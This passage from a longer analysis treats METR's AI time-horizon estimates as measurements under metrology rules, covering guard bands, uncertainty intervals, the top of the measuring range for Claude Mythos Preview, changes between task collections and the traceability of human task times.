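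A guard band that applies a fixed factor to METR's published figures protects about equally along the scale, because those figures behave like abilities. The protection becomes uneven if the law's minutes and hours are meant as actual human working time.

On the same older tasks, METR estimated GPT-4o's horizon at 9.2 minutes with its own software platform and 6.0 minutes with Inspect. GPT-4o scored significantly better on METR's platform, so the difference was probably real. On METR's straight-line scale, it amounts to 0.62 of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.5. On the simplified scale above, moving 0.62 steps within the flat region would change the horizon in human time by a factor of about 5.5, for example from 16 minutes to just under 3.

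Working in ability also limits the effect of some errors in the human times. According to ErnestScribbler, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplied every task's time by the same factor would leave the AIs' abilities unchanged and affect only the conversion of the 8-hour limit to ability, which the regulator does once for everyone.

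The main drawback is that few people would understand the scale. Ability has no natural unit, and one can stretch or shift the numbers without changing any prediction. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has the same problem, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Legislators can debate whether an AI should be able to do a day's work, but would struggle to debate a limit of 1.7 units. Converting back to hours helps only partly, because the public would see one limit divided by 2 and another divided by 10, and the explanation for the difference would be a fitted spline.

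The guard band might be easier to explain as a success rate. An AI's 50% horizon is below 8 hours exactly when the AI completes fewer than half of 8-hour tasks, so the guard band can be a margin below 50%. With the slope METR fitted to Opus 4.5 in December 2025, an acceptance limit of 2 hours 20 minutes corresponds to success on about 33% of 8-hour tasks. The rule could then be that an AI passes if its predicted success rate on 8-hour tasks is below a third. Opus 4.5 would not pass, because its predicted rate is 43%.

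With a shared slope, this margin means the same thing everywhere on the ability scale. If the shared slope were the one fitted to Opus 4.5, the one-step guard band in the table would require a success rate below 40% on tasks at the limit, whether the limit was 16 minutes or 8 hours. The regulator would still have to fix the slope, and the gap between 50% and 40% may look too small to matter to anyone who doesn't know it can represent a halving of the horizon. Even so, this seems the best compromise for limits in or near a flat region. At 8 hours, a factor is simpler and works just as well.

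### Whether a horizon qualifies as a measurand

OIML's procedures require a single scalar quantity, defined in enough detail to have an "essentially unique true value". The horizon is a single number, but it is doubtful that one number can describe an AI's ability, and the unanimous runs are evidence against it. Nguyen and Fithian introduced ρ because a task's difficulty and an AI's ability don't fully determine how the AI does on it. Some AIs are good at particular tasks for reasons that neither number captures, as Opus 4.6 seems to be at optimisation.

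This doesn't disqualify the horizon. OIML requires only the tested property to be a scalar, and accepts that an item can have several properties with separate limits. An inspector can pass or fail a steel block on length alone, even though the block also has a hardness.

It is harder to establish that the true value is unique. If p(t) were exactly level at 50% over some range, every task length in that range would be a 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian rule this out by assuming that the curve always falls. A nearly level curve then crosses 50% only once, but the crossing point depends heavily on which tasks the definition includes. On the simplified scale, if a change in the task distribution shifted an AI's measured ability by a quarter of a step, its horizon would change by 19% at 8 hours and by a factor of two at 10 minutes. Such shifts are likely because METR's distribution has no rigid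 selection criteria. The true value is therefore unique enough for a limit of 8 hours, but probably not for one of 10 minutes.

The chosen success rate matters as well. Moss distinguishes a "typical" horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, from a "marginal" one, for a task picked at random. The two are equal at a 50% success rate but differ by roughly a factor of ten at 80%, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculates a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 48 seconds.

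The size of that gap is disputed. A statistician who works with METR replied that his similar model, which also used the marginal definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. He suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's definition is marginal because it averages over tasks. This removes the ambiguity, but the disagreement about the numbers remains. A limit on the 50% horizon is safer because it largely avoids both problems.

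A horizon is also meaningful only if human time predicts difficulty. Human time does this well across METR's software tasks as a whole, despite the flat region. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and questioned whether the metric was sound there. They add that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The case for a unique true value is therefore much weaker for an 8-hour limit on "all work" than for one on software tasks.

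Even for software, the evidence stops at 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve beyond that point may be unusually flat or steep. If it is flat, a small gain in ability could take an AI from a 30-hour horizon to one of several hundred hours. If it is steep, horizons could almost stop growing while AIs continued to improve at the same rate. Neither would show up in a straight-line fit. An AI measured as imprecisely as Opus 4.6 would need a reading of 29 hours to fail outright, which is close to the end of the known curve.

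## Claude Mythos Preview: results at the top of the measuring range

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first AI whose time horizon reached the range that METR considers too high to measure reliably. METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May 2026 and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

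The whole interval for Mythos Preview is above the hypothetical 8-hour limit, so the model fails even under guarded rejection at 95% certainty, unlike Opus 4.6. But the lower end of the interval is only half an hour above the limit, and the estimate is at the edge of what the test can measure.

The words "or more" apply to METR's best estimate, which is also subject to sampling error. The lower end of the interval, 8.5 hours, comes closest to a figure that METR is 95% sure the true horizon exceeds. METR didn't claim that level of confidence for 16 hours.

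### Five tasks of 16 hours or more

METR placed Claude Mythos Preview's result "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

A rough calculation shows that the five longest tasks can't distinguish a horizon of 8.5 hours from one of 55. Suppose the slope of about 0.6 implied by METR's figures for Opus 4.6 also holds for Mythos Preview. On a 20-hour task, the fitted curve then predicts success 37% of the time if the horizon is 8.5 hours, 47% if it is 16 hours and 65% if it is 55 hours. Over five such tasks, the AI should solve 1.9, 2.3 or 3.2 on average. Because repeated runs on one task usually agree, the five tasks behave much like five coin tosses, and the number solved typically varies by about one.

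The many shorter tasks constrain the curve better, but mainly at the short end. Finding the 50% point then means extending the curve to longer tasks, and the result depends heavily on the slope. An AI that succeeds on 85% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 12 hours if the slope is 0.7, 18 hours if it is 0.6 and 32 hours if it is 0.5. Failures on long tasks would normally indicate the slope, but some bootstrap samples contain hardly any, because each sample has about a 37% chance of leaving out any given task family.

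Strong AIs also fail less often. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that the collection had 19 software engineering tasks of more than 8 hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. If "reliably" means on every run and each task had six runs, the model's average success rate across the 19 tasks was between 30% and 65%. That range includes 50%, so even a direct count doesn't show whether these tasks were above or below Opus 4.6's horizon.

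More tasks of the existing kind would not have raised the top of the measuring range much. All 73 tasks that METR added in January 2026 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes as running from about one minute to 30 hours.

### The verdict from the interval alone

METR's interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely above 8 hours and leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. Under OIML's rule for bare intervals, the probability that the model's time horizon is within the 8-hour limit is therefore at most 2.5%. A 16-hour limit falls inside the interval, so the rule doesn't determine whether the model meets it.

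One can also use the log-scale formula, but it needs a single estimate and METR gave only a minimum. The estimate most favourable to the developer is exactly 16 hours. The table shows the result for that estimate and, in one row, for the interval's midpoint on the log scale.

| How one reads the interval | u | Probability that the true horizon is over 8 hours | Fails at 95% certainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
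| Estimate 16 h, lower arm only | 0.32 | 98% | Yes |
| Estimate 16 h, whole interval | 0.48 | 93% | No |
| Estimate 21.6 h (the middle), whole interval | 0.48 | 98% | Yes |
| Estimate 16 h, interval reflected around it (4.7 to 30 h) | 0.63 | 86% | No |

The lower arm is the natural choice for deciding a fail, but the reflected interval is also defensible. With it, Mythos Preview would not fail in any row at 99.9% certainty.

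### A margin of 6%

A 6% reduction would bring the lower end of the interval from 8.5 hours to 8. Most of METR's estimates of bias are larger. Its central estimate of the bias from errors in task lengths is about 30% for the best AIs, with up to 60% possible. The next table applies such reductions to Mythos Preview, using u from the lower arm.

| Reduction | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability that the true horizon is over 8 hours |
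|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 98% |
| 10% | 14.4 h | 7.7 to 50 h | 97% |
| 30% | 11.2 h | 6.0 to 39 h | 85% |
| 60% | 6.4 h | 3.4 to 22 h | 24% |

The formula still gives a fail at a somewhat larger bias than the interval alone does, because it requires only 95% certainty of a breach, while the interval's lower end corresponds to 97.5%. It no longer supports a fail once the reduction exceeds about 15%, half of METR's central figure.

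The interval may also be too narrow. Widening it by 14% on the log scale, the amount ErnestScribbler found for uncertainty in the human times, would put its lower end at 7 hours 47 minutes, even without any bias.

Other evidence, however, suggests that Mythos Preview's time horizon really was over 8 hours. Cotra points to agents that had written a browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would have led one to expect. Cotra also thought it no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026. This evidence would be hard to use as proof in a case about a fine, because it comes from hand-picked projects outside the test, and under the law the verdict would have been based on the test.

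### Readings outside an instrument's range

The Joint Committee's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) defines a measuring interval as the set of values that an instrument can measure with a specified uncertainty under defined conditions. An instrument may still display a value outside that interval, but the uncertainty on its certificate doesn't apply to that value. ISO/IEC 17025 similarly requires a laboratory to validate a standard method before using it outside its intended scope.

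With its 16-hour notice, METR in effect declared the top of a measuring interval. The lower end of its published range, 8.5 hours, is within the interval that METR trusts. The upper end, 55 hours, is nearly twice the length of METR's longest task and depends entirely on extending the curve. A regulator can therefore put some weight on the 8.5-hour figure but very little on the 55-hour one.

When a concentration is too high for the instrument, chemists often dilute the sample by a known factor, measure it again and multiply the result by that factor. Measuring an AI's time horizon at a higher success rate has a similar effect. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, so it falls where METR has many more tasks, but it depends more on the choice of curve and on what counts as a typical task. METR declines to measure a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks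 and make the result much more sensitive to broken tasks.

If neither dilution nor validation is possible, the laboratory can report only that the value is above the range. Statisticians call such a reading censored, meaning that the value is known to exceed some bound, but not by how much. When a precise kitchen scale shows "overload", for example, the true weight is almost certainly above the scale's maximum. METR's result is weaker evidence that the true value is above the maximum, because the test is so imprecise near its maximum that an AI with a true horizon of 9 or 10 hours could plausibly have produced the same result.

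A censored reading gives only a lower bound, so it can show that an AI's time horizon exceeds a limit well below that bound, but not that it is within any limit. The table shows what the Mythos Preview result supports for several upper limits.

| Upper limit | Simple acceptance | Does the interval establish a breach? | Does the interval establish compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 h | Fail | Yes, narrowly | No |
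| 12 h | Fail | No | No |
| 16 h | Undecided, since the estimate could be exactly 16 h | No | No |
| 40 h | No verdict | No | No |
| 60 h | No verdict | No | Only by trusting the 55-hour end |

No task in the collection is long enough to test the result in the last row. The whole interval is below 60 hours, so a regulator who applied the interval rule mechanically would still pass the AI and claim at least a 97.5% probability that it complies. A legal rule should therefore state the measuring interval as well as the guard band, and bar regulators from passing an AI based on figures outside the measuring interval.

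Researchers who only want a rough estimate sometimes fill the gap with assumptions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning first. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the S-shaped curve no longer fitted well. The researchers added ten invented benchmarks with human times between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that the model would score zero on all of them. They tested how sensitive the result was to this assumption, and it is reasonable as a working estimate. In a conformity test, though, the assumed zeros would take the place of measured failures, and a developer or a regulator could change the verdict by changing the human times assigned to the invented benchmarks.

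### Two task collections as two instruments

The lasting fix for too short a range is a new instrument, and METR has already changed instruments once. Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, including 26 that got a new human time. The other 102 tasks, 45% of the new collection, are unchanged.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 AIs that had horizons on the old collection. It left out the others because developers had withdrawn them, because they needed different software to run the tests, or because they had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. It lists both the old and new results for seven AIs. Metrologists often compare two laboratories by dividing the difference between their results by the combined expanded uncertainty, √(U₁² + U₂²), and they consider the results compatible if this ratio is 1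 or less. The last column gives this ratio, calculated on the log scale.

| AI | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change | Difference divided by combined U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 0.20 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 0.31 |
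| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 0.07 |

All seven AIs pass this check, consistent with METR's remark that the new estimates generally fall inside the old intervals. But the check is too lenient here because it assumes independent errors. METR points out that its intervals describe a draw of entirely new tasks, while the two collections overlap substantially. Estimates from collections that share so many tasks should agree much more closely than estimates from collections that share none.

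The changes also follow a pattern, with time-horizon estimates falling for the oldest AIs and rising for the newer ones. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The change in task difficulty that METR suspects would be more likely to produce this pattern than random error in individual estimates.

If a law had set the limit at 8 hours on the original collection, lawmakers would have had to choose in January between keeping that number and converting it. If they kept it, an AI could become non-compliant without having changed. GPT-5, for example, would have passed a 3-hour limit on the old tasks and failed it on the new ones. If they converted it, the new limit would depend on which AI's change in horizon they used to scale it. Using Opus 4.5 turns 8 hours into about 8 hours 51 minutes, while using GPT-5 gives 12 hours 24 minutes. Opus 4.5 is closer to the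 limit, but its old horizon was also the least certain of the seven.

A regulator that adjusts the limit before switching task collections needs AIs it can run on both the old and new tasks. METR nearly lost two of these, an early GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview, and had to run them on the new tasks with its old software before they were withdrawn. A regulator could avoid this problem by storing a few AIs whose weights are public and testing them on every new collection. Metrologists do the same with check standards, stable objects that they measure repeatedly to see whether an instrument has drifted. But testing a stored AI with a 2-hour horizon would reveal little about the scale at 16 hours, so the regulator would have to keep adding stronger ones.

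### Newer AIs and the collection of November 2026

The Time Horizon 1.1 log ends with Mythos Preview. As of September 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November, more than six months after the Mythos result. At a doubling time of 129 days, horizons would have nearly tripled in that time, and a regulator with a limit of 16 hours or more would have had no usable test for any leading AI.

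*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the headline result that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

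If a working week means 40 hours and the figure is a 50% horizon, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is five times the 8-hour limit. It would fail under guarded rejection at 95% certainty as long as u was below 0.98, and every METR estimate considered here has a smaller u than that. Reducing the horizon by 60% to correct for bias would leave 16 hours, which would still fail if u were no more than 0.42. An 8-hour limit that was hard to apply to Opus 4.6 in February is therefore much easier to apply to the best AIs of November. It would still be hard to apply to AIs near 8 hours, and a higher limit could be hard to apply to the best AIs.

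The longer tasks extend the range, but Faisal says most of their human times are estimates. Some of the open-ended tasks also need human graders. In one of them, AIs designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. When people judge success, their disagreements add to the measurement uncertainty, and the bootstrap over tasks and runs doesn't detect an error that all the graders share. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts difficulty, especially as collections include more long tasks. The November update includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

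### Whether human time is a traceable reference

People can trust a shop scale's reading across cities and decades because it is traceable. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines a result as traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. The shop's test weight has a certificate from a laboratory, whose weights have certificates from a national institute, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram.

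A time horizon has no traceability chain, even though a stopwatch is traceable to the second. The horizon's reference is the amount of work a skilled newcomer does in an hour, and no institute maintains that unit. The stopwatch measures how long a particular person took, so if the people METR hires next year are faster, the recorded task lengths will fall and the same AI will get a shorter horizon.

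The chain is weakest for the longest tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, 16% of tasks of 8 hours or more have human timings, down from 43% (6 of 14) in the original collection, so the collection extended its range by relying more on estimates.

Censoring also affects the human reference times. *Measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a review of METR's original study, reports that human attempts counted as failures if they ran past 8 hours. METR has a few timings of 8 hours or more, so the cut-off may not have applied everywhere. Where it did, only the fastest people would have produced usable times for long tasks. Suppose a task typically takes 10 hours, everyone would finish it eventually, and individual times vary as much as METR found. About 39% of people would finish within 8 hours, and the geometric mean of their times would be about 4.6 hours. The task would then be recorded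 at less than half its true length, which would make AI horizons too short.

An hour may also represent more work at the top of the scale than at the bottom. This would happen if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether it did, and asked METR for the data. Such a difference would distort the doubling time, which had held up in every other check.

Better timing of long tasks would fix much of this, but it would take a lot of work. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* estimates that the existing, incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years, and predicts that the effort will grow exponentially with task length. It also predicts that the results will be less meaningful, because most jobs of 16 hours or more aren't fully self-contained.

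Companies' own data show how much the choice of work matters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style figures for matching models. The METR-style figures are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. In Faisal's account of the comparison, OpenAI's internal horizon is about 16 minutes, so the METR-style equivalent is nearly 9 hours. Naam derives the METR-style figures from a general capability index, so part of the gap may be extrapolation error. But a factor of 33 is far outside any uncertainty METR reports, so the two figures almost certainly measure different quantities in the same unit.

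When a laboratory can't trace its results to the international system of units, ISO/IEC 17025 lets it use another suitable reference, such as a certified reference material or a clearly described method that users accept as fit for the purpose and that comparisons between laboratories support. For AI time horizons, the reference could be a fixed set of tasks, each with a certificate stating how many people completed it, who they were, how long they took and how uncertain the average is. METR's shorter tasks are fairly close to that standard. Certifying tasks near an 8-hour limit would first require paying enough people to finish them.
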